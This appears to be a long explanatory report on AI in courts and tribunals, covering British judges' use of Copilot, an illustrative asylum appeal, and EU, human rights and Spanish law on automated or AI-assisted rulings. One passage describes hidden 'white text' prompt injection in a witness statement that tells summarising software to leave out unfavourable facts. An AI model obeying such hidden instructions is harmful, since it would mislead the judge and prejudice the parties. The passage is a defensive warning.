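Judges in British tribunals have a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot that keeps what they enter private. It is a general-purpose chatbot, whereas Nevada commissioned a tool for one kind of ruling. Judges may use Copilot to summarise a case file, but the reasoning and the outcome have to be their own. A tax judge who tried it on a narrow dispute between lawyers could separate summarising from deciding fairly easily. This is harder for immigration judges, because what to include in a summary of an asylum appeal can depend on whether the judge believes the appellant.

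### A tax judge explains what he did

The First-tier Tribunal hears appeals against many kinds of official decision, including those of HMRC, the tax authority. In August 2025 one of its tax judges, Christopher McNall, ended a ruling with eight paragraphs on his use of AI. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the ruling as apparently the first published British decision of its kind. Another judge, Sir Colin Birss, had used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023 and called it "jolly useful", according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026).

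McNall's case, *VP Evans v The Commissioners for HMRC* (First-tier Tribunal, 2025), combined eleven appeals about capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about 15 million pounds at stake. He had to decide only whether HMRC should hand over five categories of documents that the taxpayers wanted. HMRC replied that it had already disclosed 417 documents. McNall ordered a further search for four of the categories, two of which he narrowed, partly because the taxpayers held eight documents missing from HMRC's list. He refused the fifth category, which covered HMRC's internal papers and its correspondence with foreign tax authorities.

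He used Copilot mainly to summarise the documents, which were five written submissions and their enclosures. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research, and he wrote that the weighing of the arguments and the terms of the order were entirely his own work.

McNall thought the case suited this approach because it was a separate procedural question that he could decide on paper, with both sides' agreement. Everything he needed was in the written material, and he heard no evidence and did not have to judge anyone's credibility. These conditions also made mistakes easy to catch, and both sides had barristers who would have noticed at once if the ruling had misstated their arguments.

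McNall acknowledged that judges don't generally have to describe how they prepared a ruling, but he considered it appropriate to do so here because this was the first decision in which he had used AI. He cited a 2024 direction from the Senior President of Tribunals that encourages judges to make full use of tools that help them produce decisions quickly. He also cited an Upper Tribunal ruling that requires a fair reading of a decision to show that the judge exercised independent judgement.

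The decision reproduces neither the summaries nor McNall's instructions to Copilot, so a fair reading can't show everything. But it contains signs of close attention. For example, he works through five possible reasons why HMRC's case didn't mention certain letters and calls one inherently implausible.

### The rules for judges

The senior judiciary first issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and last updated it in October 2025. The latest version, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), covers judges in courts and tribunals and their staff. EIN, an information service on immigration law, reproduces the full text in *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*.

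The guidance lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task, provided the judge makes sure the summary is accurate. It advises against using AI for legal research that the judge can't verify independently. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots do not reason convincingly. Judges may not enter private information into a public chatbot. They are personally responsible for everything that appears in their name, and they "must always read the underlying documents".

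That last rule is the most important safeguard, but it limits the time saved, as a thorough review would in Nevada. A judge who reads the whole file can still use a summary to navigate it and to write the background section faster.

The guidance also warns about "white text", which is text hidden in a document, such as by using a white font on a white background. Readers cannot see it, but the software reads it and may follow any instructions it contains. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a witness statement telling the software to leave unfavourable facts out of its summary, and a judge who relied on that summary would have no reason to suspect the omission.

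Judges who follow the guidance need not tell the parties that they used AI, so McNall's disclosure was voluntary. Lawyers now face stricter rules in one respect, because judges do not sign a statement that they have checked a summary against the file. After a series of invented citations, the Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber changed its judicial review claim form. A lawyer must now sign a statement that every authority cited exists and supports the point in question, according to Mondaq's *Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives Client Confidentiality*.

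In October 2026 Birss, now the lead judge for AI, issued a position statement with firmer wording. According to Legal Cheek, it states that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case" or displace a judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. A central steering group will oversee the development, testing and introduction of all such tools.

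### What the immigration tool does

Immigration judges have been trained to use a restricted version of Copilot and have official approval to use it to prepare for hearings and write decisions. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes the training material. Before a hearing, the software can outline the case and summarise the bundle, the documents that each side submits. The summary organises the evidence and sets out the events in order. The software can also list the issues in dispute and use that list to fill in a decision template.

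In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, the Senior President of Tribunals, said the tool can also summarise the background, witness statements and arguments before the hearing, so judges would arrive better prepared. They then have two weeks to deliver a decision. Once a judge has written the decision, the software can compare it with the evidence and submissions and identify anything the judge has not addressed.

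The material forbids judges from using the tool for analysis, and they alone are responsible for the judgment. HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts, likewise says that AI plays no part in analysing or balancing evidence or arguments. Dingemans's description fits the October guidance if judges use the summary as a guide to the bundle, but not if "already done" means that they no longer need to read the bundle.

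### How large the backlog is

The caseload of the First-tier Tribunal's immigration chamber helps explain Copilot's appeal. EIN's *Review of digital reform of tribunals highlights challenges* reports official statistics for October to December 2025, when the chamber had 139,000 open cases, 86% more than a year earlier. About 80,000 of them concerned asylum. The chamber received 32,000 appeals in those three months and closed 14,000. A case took 58 weeks on average.

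Eastern Eye reports a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals but gives no source or date. The figure does not match the official statistics for the end of 2025, though it could be a later count, since the total backlog was growing by about 18,000 a quarter. At the rate it closed cases in the last quarter of 2025, the chamber would need about two and a half years to clear its open cases, even if nobody filed another appeal.

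Much of the delay arises before a judge opens the file, and a summary for the judge does not reduce it. One team of legal officers, who manage cases before the hearing, had 20 staff and 19,000 outstanding tasks, according to an Administrative Justice Council report that EIN reproduces. Legal officers also spent time checking whether the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, had supplied the right documents.

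Copilot could still help with another problem in the same report. Many people without a lawyer submit disorganised evidence, and judges often receive several overlapping bundles. An index of the documents would save a judge time, and she could check it quickly by opening the pages it lists. A list of disputed issues is harder to check because she has to know both sides' arguments first.

### One asylum appeal

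Suppose a man without a lawyer appeals against a refusal of asylum. He told the Home Office in his interview that police in his home town detained him in March, after a demonstration, but his later witness statement gives the month as May. In its refusal letter, the Home Office accepted that he attended the demonstration but not that the police detained him. It added that he could in any case live safely in the capital. His bundle includes, near the end, a photographed letter from his sister, who lives in the capital and writes that men came to her flat looking for him.

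Copilot first puts these events in order. It has to give the detention a date, so it may use March and leave out the other date. The judge then has no reason to ask about the discrepancy at the hearing. If the Home Office's representative raises it, the omission does little harm. But if the judge notices the discrepancy only while writing her decision, the man can no longer easily explain that the interpreter confused two months, and she may hold the contradiction against him. If she never notices it, he may win on an account she would otherwise have questioned.

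The software could make the opposite mistake and include both dates but leave out a letter in which he complained about the interpreter the day after the interview. The judge would then start the hearing with a doubt that the letter could have resolved. Either way, deciding whether the two dates are a trivial slip or a reason to disbelieve him is part of judging credibility, which the rules reserve for the judge.

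The next step is to list the disputed issues. The man's statement describes the detention at length but doesn't mention the capital, because he didn't realise that his case could turn on whether he could live there safely. Software that compares the refusal letter with his statement may record that he accepts he could. The decision template then lists the question as settled, and the hearing is mostly about the detention. The judge might believe his whole account of the detention and still dismiss his appeal.

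A careful judge would wonder why anyone would concede that point and still appeal, but she would first have to notice it on a list she had good reason to think was routine. Whether silence amounts to agreement is a legal judgement, and it is especially delicate when the person has no lawyer and reads the refusal letter in a second language.

The final check may miss the same error. If Copilot compares the draft decision with summaries that omit the sister's letter, it will not report that the decision ignores the letter. Checking the draft against the original bundle would be safer. Birss's own practice is safer still in one respect, because he writes his judgment before giving it to Copilot. According to Rozenberg's *Judging AI*, Birss asks Copilot to find internal inconsistencies in a finished draft and doesn't always agree with what it finds. In the asylum appeal, Copilot selects material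 before the judge has written anything, and its selection influences which questions the judge asks.

The man can ask for a further appeal to the Upper Tribunal on a point of law. He would have to notice that the decision never mentions his sister's letter and argue that this was a legal error. He would not know that software had drawn up the list of issues unless the judge chose to tell him.

### Critics and the courts service

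AI experts and barristers told Eastern Eye that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring for errors before the courts use them widely. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, accepts that AI might ease some administrative pressure but has reservations about several uses, according to Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026). The society is particularly concerned about interpreting, where it wants a human to catch nuances that affect the meaning of evidence.

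Copilot has already caused one well-known error in British public life. Police helped justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a game in Birmingham with a report that mentioned a football match between the Israeli club and West Ham, which Copilot had invented. The tool has less opportunity to invent things when a judge asks it to summarise a fixed set of documents, so the incident is weak evidence of how often such a summary would be wrong.

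The nearest measured error rate comes from the Home Office's trial of a separate tool that summarises asylum interviews for its own officials. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the trial because they were too flawed, according to *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Open Rights Group. Presumably somebody had noticed those errors, and a fluent summary that left out one changed date might well have stayed in the trial. EIN reports that the Home Office found the tool saved time without apparently affecting the quality of decisions, but acknowledged that the summaries were occasionally inaccurate and didn't refer to the passages they relied on.

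An official may therefore refuse a claim after reading an AI summary of the interview, and the judge hearing the appeal may then read an AI summary of a bundle that includes the refusal. A legal opinion described in Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* concludes that the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not telling applicants about its tools. Applicants can't correct a summary they don't know exists. The opinion concerns the Home Office, but applicants would face the same problem in a tribunal that did not disclose its use of Copilot.

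The courts service responded to the criticism by saying that the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and that its development followed the Ministry of Justice's principles for responsible AI. Transcription carries much less risk, because the judge has already decided what to say. But the training material also covers case outlines, bundle summaries and lists of issues, so the response does not answer the critics' main concern. The courts service could address it by having judges prepare issue lists for a sample of appeals without the tool and comparing them with Copilot's.

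Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence* reports a broader warning from Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the most senior judges in England and Wales. She said that if courts design, buy and evaluate AI mainly to improve efficiency, management goals may come to override the judiciary's constitutional role. In the immigration chamber, this could happen without anyone telling judges to read less, if managers scheduled more hearings per week on the assumption that the summaries save time.

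The people who decide asylum appeals may also change. In June 2026 the government planned legislation for a new appeals authority, according to *UK plans to use trained members of public in asylum appeal cases* (Biçer, 2026). Its adjudicators would come from a range of backgrounds and receive training similar to that of magistrates (Biçer, 2026). Newly trained adjudicators would probably depend more on a list of issues than experienced immigration judges, who may sense that something is missing from it.

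### Vos on what machines could decide

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales until he retires at the end of October 2026, expects machines to do much more than summarise. He often cites pensions and benefits as decisions that the government already automates. In a lecture at Durham, *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) said that people generally don't object to AI deciding the amount of a pension or a social security benefit. For the courts, he gave the example of compensation for personal injury, where he suggested that claimants might prefer a machine's immediate figure, based on "well-established mechanical principles", to a similar figure from a judge two years later.

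Vos argues that a court's decision differs from a ministry's because it is final. Someone who disagrees with the government's calculation of her pension can challenge it in court, but the court's ruling is "your last chance to assert your rights", he told judges in Edinburgh in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026). He says people should give up a human judge only with fully informed consent, and only after a careful public debate and a change in the law. *UK judge says AI will decide cases* (Sinha, 2026) reports that he repeated the demand for consent in Sydney in August 2026.

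On this view, an authority may calculate a benefit by machine as long as a human can decide the final appeal. That human must be able to question the method as well as the arithmetic. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, the software did the arithmetic correctly but used a flawed method.

Consent protects people less than it seems to. In the Edinburgh speech, Vos also predicted that parties would at first have to agree to a machine's decision, but that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic" because machines are so much faster and cheaper. Someone who accepts a machine because a judge would take more than a year has agreed under pressure. The state that offers her the choice is also responsible for the delay and, in a tribunal, is her opponent.

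Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, is also sceptical of compromises like Copilot, in which judges decide with a machine's help. He calls this a "half-way house" because checking the machine's advice takes time and money. He expects people to want machines to settle minor disputes, and cites eBay's claim to resolve 60 million disputes a year. But the time and money spent on checking could equally be a reason to limit judges' tools to work that they can check quickly, such as an index with page references.

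He also considers having machines decide first and humans hear appeals, but sees difficulties in deciding where to draw the line. In asylum cases, for example, the existing further appeal deals with points of law, so if a machine replaced the first judge, no human might ever hear the man explain the two dates. A human appeal would be an adequate safeguard only if the judge heard the facts afresh.

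### Briggs on what human judges add

Like Vos, Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, expects that courts will need AI. In *AI and Civil Justice*, a speech about the civil courts, Briggs (2026) predicts a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims, because chatbots now let people without lawyers draft them almost free of charge. He accepts that summaries and similar aids will make judges faster, but not nearly fast enough to cope. He expects the courts will then face pressure to let AI decide cases.

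He calls this a "democratic question" that the public should settle, because it pays for the courts and lives with their decisions. He guesses that most taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would at present want a human if they could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or face financial ruin. By that test, most asylum appeals would need a human judge. So would some benefit appeals over modest amounts, because someone who loses a few hundred pounds a month can lose her home, which makes the sum in dispute a poor guide to which public-law cases a machine could decide.

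Briggs believes that human judges have a central and mainly irreplaceable role. They swear an oath, serve the public and answer to professional standards, while a few large companies, mostly American, own the AI platforms and run them for profit. He thinks humans are better than AI at equity and mercy. He thinks they are also better at reasoning for now, but concedes that this may change. He urges lawyers and academics to identify the irreplaceable qualities of human judges soon and persuade taxpayers to fund them.

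Mercy may matter less in administrative courts than Briggs's general argument suggests, because a tribunal can't cancel a correctly calculated debt out of sympathy. In the asylum appeal, the more useful human quality is the ability to notice when a frightened witness has misunderstood a question and rephrase it. Good judges do this, but they may do it less often if they arrive at the hearing with a list of the points that supposedly matter.

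Briggs is also concerned about what would happen if AI decided cases and drafted the reasons, and the judge only approved its plan and reviewed the text. People might no longer get the human judge they expect, and judges who mostly review drafts might lose the skill of deciding cases. Copilot's permitted role in the immigration chamber is much more limited, but a template that already contains the background, arguments and issues leaves the judge less to construct.

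He wants complete openness about how far AI assists or replaces judges, and describes Brazil's rules as an example of the choices involved. Brazilian judges may decide whether to mention AI in a ruling, but the court's internal system must record its use automatically. A similar record in the immigration chamber would let the Upper Tribunal check whether appeals succeed more often in cases where the judge used Copilot, but it would help the man with the sister's letter only if he could see it too.

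## What European Union and human rights law require of a human judge

Courts in the European Union must comply with the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that software makes alone. Neither law has an article requiring a judge to be human. The case for such a requirement rests on a recital (a paragraph in a law's preamble) and on the human right to a fair hearing.

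### Which court tools are high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are legal but must meet certain conditions. Annex III lists these systems, and point 8(a) covers those intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to "a concrete set of facts". This wording is from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that marks the July 2026 changes. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, build in automatic logging and state its accuracy in the instructions.

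Annex III also lists tools that authorities use to decide on essential benefits, and tools that help them examine asylum, visa and residence applications. An asylum seeker's case could therefore pass through one high-risk system at the ministry and another at the court.

However, the Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written by people. Germany's payment-order program and the Hungarian systems that compare applications with public registers probably fall outside it, although no human considers the individual case in either. As a result, a tool that only helps a judge can be subject to stricter rules than one that decides alone.

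Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it.
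- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The developer decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document this assessment, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their health, finances or reliability.

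### An anonymiser, a draft generator and a summariser

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) are meant to explain how these rules apply in practice. The Act set a deadline of February 2026 for the final version, but Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's alert, still described the guidelines as a draft after the amendments of late July. The Commission also gives examples from courts on its online help desk for the Act. These examples are useful but do not bind judges who later interpret the Act.

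An anonymiser, which removes names from rulings before publication, is the easiest of the three to classify. The Commission treats it as a purely ancillary tool because it neither interprets the facts or the law nor affects who wins. It therefore falls outside point 8(a), and its developer needs neither an exemption nor registration. A bad anonymiser could still expose an asylum seeker to her persecutors, but that would be a data protection failure and wouldn't change the ruling.

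A system that drafts judgments is high-risk because it analyses the facts and submissions, finds the relevant law and writes the reasoning and outcome, which covers both functions in point 8(a). The Commission considers either function sufficient, although the text joins them with "and". Its example is software that drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders from structured data and templates. It rules out any exemption for such a tool because the tool is so close to the decision. A developer can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules, since the Commission assesses the combined system. Software that only polishes the style of a judgment the judge has already written would qualify for an exemption.

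A tool that summarises the case file may or may not be high-risk, depending on what it does. In the Commission's view, a tool that puts documented events in order and refers the judge to the relevant pages is outside point 8(a), because it only organises the material. It may fall within point 8(a) if it summarises or selects the key arguments. A tool that extracts facts and groups similar claims could still count as preparatory, but not if it also suggests text for the decision.

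This distinction would be hard to apply to the case of the man in the previous section who gave two different months for his detention. A timeline that lists both months, with page numbers, organises the evidence, but if it leaves one out, it influences the outcome, even though nobody would call the omission applying the law.

So a summariser that selects arguments or lists the disputed issues should count as high-risk, but a searchable chronology that preserves contradictions should not. If the summary also rates the claimant's reliability, it probably amounts to profiling, for which no exemption is available. The Commission is more lenient about a tool that checks a finished draft against the file for unanswered questions, as long as it doesn't assess credibility or suggest answers. This fits Birss's practice of writing first and consulting Copilot afterwards.

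A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, because whether point 8(a) applies depends on a system's intended use. A judge might ask the chatbot to write her reasons even though its developer never offered it to courts. In *The AI Act*, Kiejnich-Kruk (2026) also discusses difficulties in interpreting the Act's provisions on justice.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The Act also names automation bias explicitly and requires that they be able to "remain aware" of it.

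The article mainly covers design, so a developer could comply by giving the judge a warning, the sources behind each paragraph and a button to reject the draft, even if the judge never uses any of them. The EU institutions' data protection authority, the EDPS (2025), cautions that adding a human doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to shift responsibility away from the system. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly treats the overseer as part of a combined decision process that an organisation has to manage. For a court, that could mean giving judges enough time to read the files and not counting rejected drafts against their productivity. Whether this kind of oversight works has to be tested in experiments.

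The logging rules could provide some evidence of what judges do, but they are looser for courts than for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Logs for those biometric systems must record when each use began and ended and who verified the results. For systems that draft judgments, Article 12 requires only a record of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, so the log might not show how long a judge spent on a draft.

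Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if a court or authority bases the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

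A reasoned judgment should already contain the main elements of the decision, so claimants in court would mainly use the right to an explanation to find out what the software contributed. If a judge relied on an AI summary, the claimant could learn that and ask whether the summary included her medical report. But the right doesn't apply if the developer has validly classified its summariser as exempt, and the claimant has no part in that classification.

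### Whether the AI Act forbids an AI judge

People who say that EU law requires human judges are usually referring to Recital 61 of the AI Act. It allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, and says that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". DATUREX, a data protection consultancy, reproduces the text in *Recital 61*. A recital can help a court interpret an unclear article, but it cannot create a prohibition that the articles don't contain.

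Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the forbidden uses of AI, doesn't mention judging. The best textual argument for a prohibition is that point 8(a) of Annex III covers only systems that "assist" a judicial authority, which presupposes that there is still an authority to assist. But read literally, the same word would exclude software that replaces the judge from point 8(a), so that software would face fewer duties than a tool that summarises documents. A court would probably avoid this absurd result by reading "assist" broadly, which would make an AI judge high-risk but not illegal.

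Article 14 doesn't clearly forbid an AI judge either. It requires that a human be able to reject the output in any particular situation, but a supervisor of a thousand automated rulings might have that power without considering each one. The rules on biometric identification are stricter. At least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. When police use live facial recognition in public, no decision with adverse legal effects may rest solely on the system's output. The legislators therefore knew how to require a human check in every case, but they did not require one for courts.

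On this reading, the AI Act's binding articles don't prohibit an AI judge. Recital 61 still supports a strict interpretation of the duty of human oversight, and a government that relied on the lack of a prohibition would be acting against the Act's stated purpose. A claimant who wants an automated judgment set aside would do better to start with the GDPR or her right to a fair hearing.

### The postponed dates

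The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The reasons given in its preamble are that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The high-risk duties generally apply to systems in service before December 2027 only once their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union has made clear that this grace period also covers later copies of the same type and model. A ministry could therefore install a drafting tool in one court in November 2027 and later extend it, unchanged, to every court in the country. If courts count as public authorities, which seems likely, the tool would not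 have to meet the high-risk duties until August 2030. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change and end the grace period early.

It is unclear whether claimants can already use the right to an explanation in Article 86. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the article that makes a system high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that she already has the right because Annex III lists the tool, while the court could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet. The duty to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to decide about them is also postponed, so a claimant may not know that one was used in her case.

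### How a credit score became a decision

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, has no comparable gap. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The central judgment on this right is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the credit scores that Schufa sells to banks.

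A lender turned down a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from Schufa. She asked Schufa to show her the data it held on her and delete what she considered wrong. Schufa told her her score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ sued the state in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

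Article 22 has three conditions, and the court found that the score met all of them. "Decision" is a broad term that can include the result of a calculation. The calculation was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it generally didn't know how Schufa had calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

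The judgment treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never objects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A court can probably rely only on the last of these. Consent, which Vos favours, is a weak basis here because, according to the GDPR's preamble, people can rarely consent freely when dealing with a public authority.

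The safeguards must at least allow a person to obtain human involvement, put their case and contest the decision. Article 22 GDPR lists these rights only for the contract and consent exceptions, but the CJEU used a recital to extend them to decisions authorised by national law. A recital can therefore carry considerable weight, but this one filled out an existing requirement in Article 22 for "suitable measures". The AI Act has no article on judging for recital 61 to fill out in the same way.

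A ruling issued by software directly to a claimant would be the clearest case of an automated decision, and it would be unlawful unless legislation authorised it and let the claimant bring in a human. Germany's payment order fits this exception fairly well, because the debtor can have a judge hear the case by objecting. If the decision relies on sensitive data, the legislation must also serve a substantial public interest and be proportionate, unless the person has explicitly consented. These extra conditions would apply to many asylum and disability cases, which depend on people's religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or health.

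Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a company that appeals a tax assessment can't rely on it. The article is also hard to enforce against courts, because data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. A claimant would usually have to raise the point in her own case or on appeal.

### A draft that the judge nearly always signs

Suppose an administrative court in the EU uses software to draft rulings on housing benefit, and judges adopt 98 of every 100 drafts without changing the outcome. A judge signs each ruling, so it is formally a human decision, as the bank's refusal was in OQ's case. A claimant could argue that the draft is the real decision, because it comes from automated processing of her personal data, it affects her home, and the judge almost always follows it.

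The court could reply that 98% agreement proves very little. If the software is good and the law leaves no choice, a careful judge who reads every file would also agree with nearly every draft. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that OQ's case depended on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. A claimant would need similar evidence about how the judges use the drafts. If the court tested the judges with a few deliberately wrong drafts and they signed most of those too, her argument would be much stronger.

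The gap in protection is also smaller, because a judge has the file and must give reasons for the ruling, whereas the bank couldn't explain Schufa's score. But if a private supplier or the justice ministry runs the software and the court can't say why the draft left out a document, the claimant is in much the same position as OQ. The court can avoid this by keeping every draft with its sources.

Another question is whether the draft evaluates her as a person. A credit score obviously does, and so does a draft that describes her testimony as unreliable. A draft that only compares her rent with a legal limit is closer to arithmetic, although it uses her personal data and profiling can cover a person's financial situation.

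The reasoning in OQ's case plausibly applies to a draft that a judge signs without considering the case, as Mergaliyev describes for travel bans in Kazakhstan. It is much less convincing when applied to a judge who hears the claimant, reads the file and then agrees with the software, even if she agrees 98 times out of 100. The judgment concerned a private company and its customers, so extending it to judges would be a new step.

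If a court extended it, issuing drafts that judges had not read would require a legal basis with safeguards, or judges would have to start examining the drafts properly. Either would be better for the claimant than having a judge sign an automated decision as if it were their own. Kazakhstan's Digital Code may do the opposite, by exempting rulings that a judge merely confirms.

### Whether a tribunal has to be human

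Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights uses almost the same words. Neither specifies that the tribunal must consist of humans, presumably because the drafters took this for granted.

The two rights cover different disputes. The Convention's article applies to criminal charges and to disputes over civil rights, including most disputes about welfare benefits. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the article doesn't cover the deportation of foreigners or ordinary tax assessments. The Charter has no such restriction but binds member states only when they implement EU law, as they do in most asylum cases. A dispute over national income tax may therefore fall under neither, and the claimant would have to rely on her national constitution.

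The argument for a human tribunal begins with *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, meaning technical competence and moral integrity. Software might prove competent, but integrity is a quality of people, who can refuse an improper instruction and lose their post for accepting a bribe. A hearing also presupposes someone who can listen, ask an unexpected question and change their mind.

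Independence is a particular problem in administrative courts if a ministry controls the software, because the state is always a party to the case. A change to the software could affect thousands of cases without anyone noticing, and so without the scandal a minister would cause by telephoning a judge about a pending case.

Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations' Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, took up these concerns in a report to the General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025). She considers access to a human judge essential to judicial independence, according to the International Association of Judges' summary, *AI in judicial systems*. She also calls for transparency, digital training for judges and judicial oversight of new technology. Scoop quotes her in *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In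 Control Of AI Use* as insisting that human beings, particularly judges, "make decisions about the design and deployment of AI tools".

A special rapporteur is an independent expert whose reports don't bind states or courts, so she is recommending how to interpret existing rights. Her demand that judges control the tools addresses the concern about ministries, but could also weaken the case for a strict rule. If independent judges designed, tested and supervised the software, someone could argue that the tribunal remained independent even when the software decided cases.

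Opponents of a strict rule can also point out that courts generally define a tribunal by its function, which is to decide disputes under the law after a proper procedure. Article 6 also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. A claimant who waits two years for a judge to confirm her disability benefit has suffered a violation too, and a machine might have prevented it. Delay is a good reason to automate undisputed cases, but a weak reason to make her give up a human judge, because the state could also shorten the wait by appointing more judges.

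### An automated first decision and a full human hearing

A more modest argument is that everyone should be able to reach a human judge, but a human need not decide first. The human rights court's older rulings give this argument considerable support. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the court accepted that an administrative authority could punish a minor traffic offence if the driver could then take the case to a tribunal that met the requirements of Article 6. It is hard to see why an official should have to make the first decision if a tribunal can then hear the whole case. Under this rule, an authority can automate decisions on parking fines or simple benefit claims.

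The possibility of appeal is a weaker justification when a court automates its own first ruling. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), a judge had investigated the defendant before helping to try him. Belgium argued that an appeal could remedy any problem, but the European Court of Human Rights refused to relax the requirements for ordinary trial courts for that reason. It distinguished these courts from the administrative and disciplinary bodies in its earlier cases. If the same logic applies to software, an authority could issue an automated refusal that a human judge then reviews, but a court could not replace the trial judge with a machine and rely on the appeal to remedy this.

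Compliance then depends on whether the later hearing covers the facts, as it does in a German administrative court. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes accepted review limited to points of law, as in *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995), a planning dispute. It accepted limited review there partly because a planning inspector had already heard the landowner and followed a procedure much like a court's. If software replaced the inspector, nobody would have heard the landowner, and limited review would be much harder to defend.

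The claimant also needs a realistic chance of getting the hearing in time, unlike the Hungarian applicants who learned about a misspelt name only after the deadline. An authority that relies on a later human hearing to justify automation should therefore state in the decision that software made it, give the reasons for it and explain how to get a hearing before a judge.

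## Rules for judges in Spain, France and Portugal

EU law leaves judges considerable freedom in how they use software before they sign a ruling, and some member states have written their own rules. Spain has a statute covering both fully automated and AI-assisted work in its courts, and an instruction for judges that adds more detailed rules. France and Portugal have ethical charters written specifically for their administrative courts.

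### Automated and assisted acts in Spain

Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 regulates digital work in the Spanish courts (BOE, 2023). Article 56 defines an automated act as a procedural act that a suitably programmed system produces without a human having to intervene in the individual case. Courts may automate routine steps and "simple" rulings that require no legal interpretation. Examples include numbering the pages of a file, issuing copies and certificates, archiving a finished case and declaring a judgment final, and courts can add others.

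Most of these tasks are clerical, but declaring a judgment final can affect someone's right to appeal. Suppose a café owner loses a case against the city over her terrace licence. The software counts the days since the court served the judgment on her and declares it final when the time for an appeal has run out. Counting days requires no legal interpretation, but if the recorded date of service is too early, the software will declare the judgment final while she can still appeal.

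Article 56 provides some protection against this, but she would still have to notice the error herself. The courts' systems must make it possible to identify an automated act as automated, trace and justify it, disable or reverse it, and do the same task without automation.

Article 57 covers assisted acts, in which software generates all or part of a draft of a complex document. The draft may support a ruling, but it becomes one only when the competent person validates the final text, on their own responsibility, and signs it in the form the law requires. That person can be a judge, a prosecutor or a *letrado*, a legally trained court official who manages the procedure and issues some rulings. The software may generate a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be able to change all of it.

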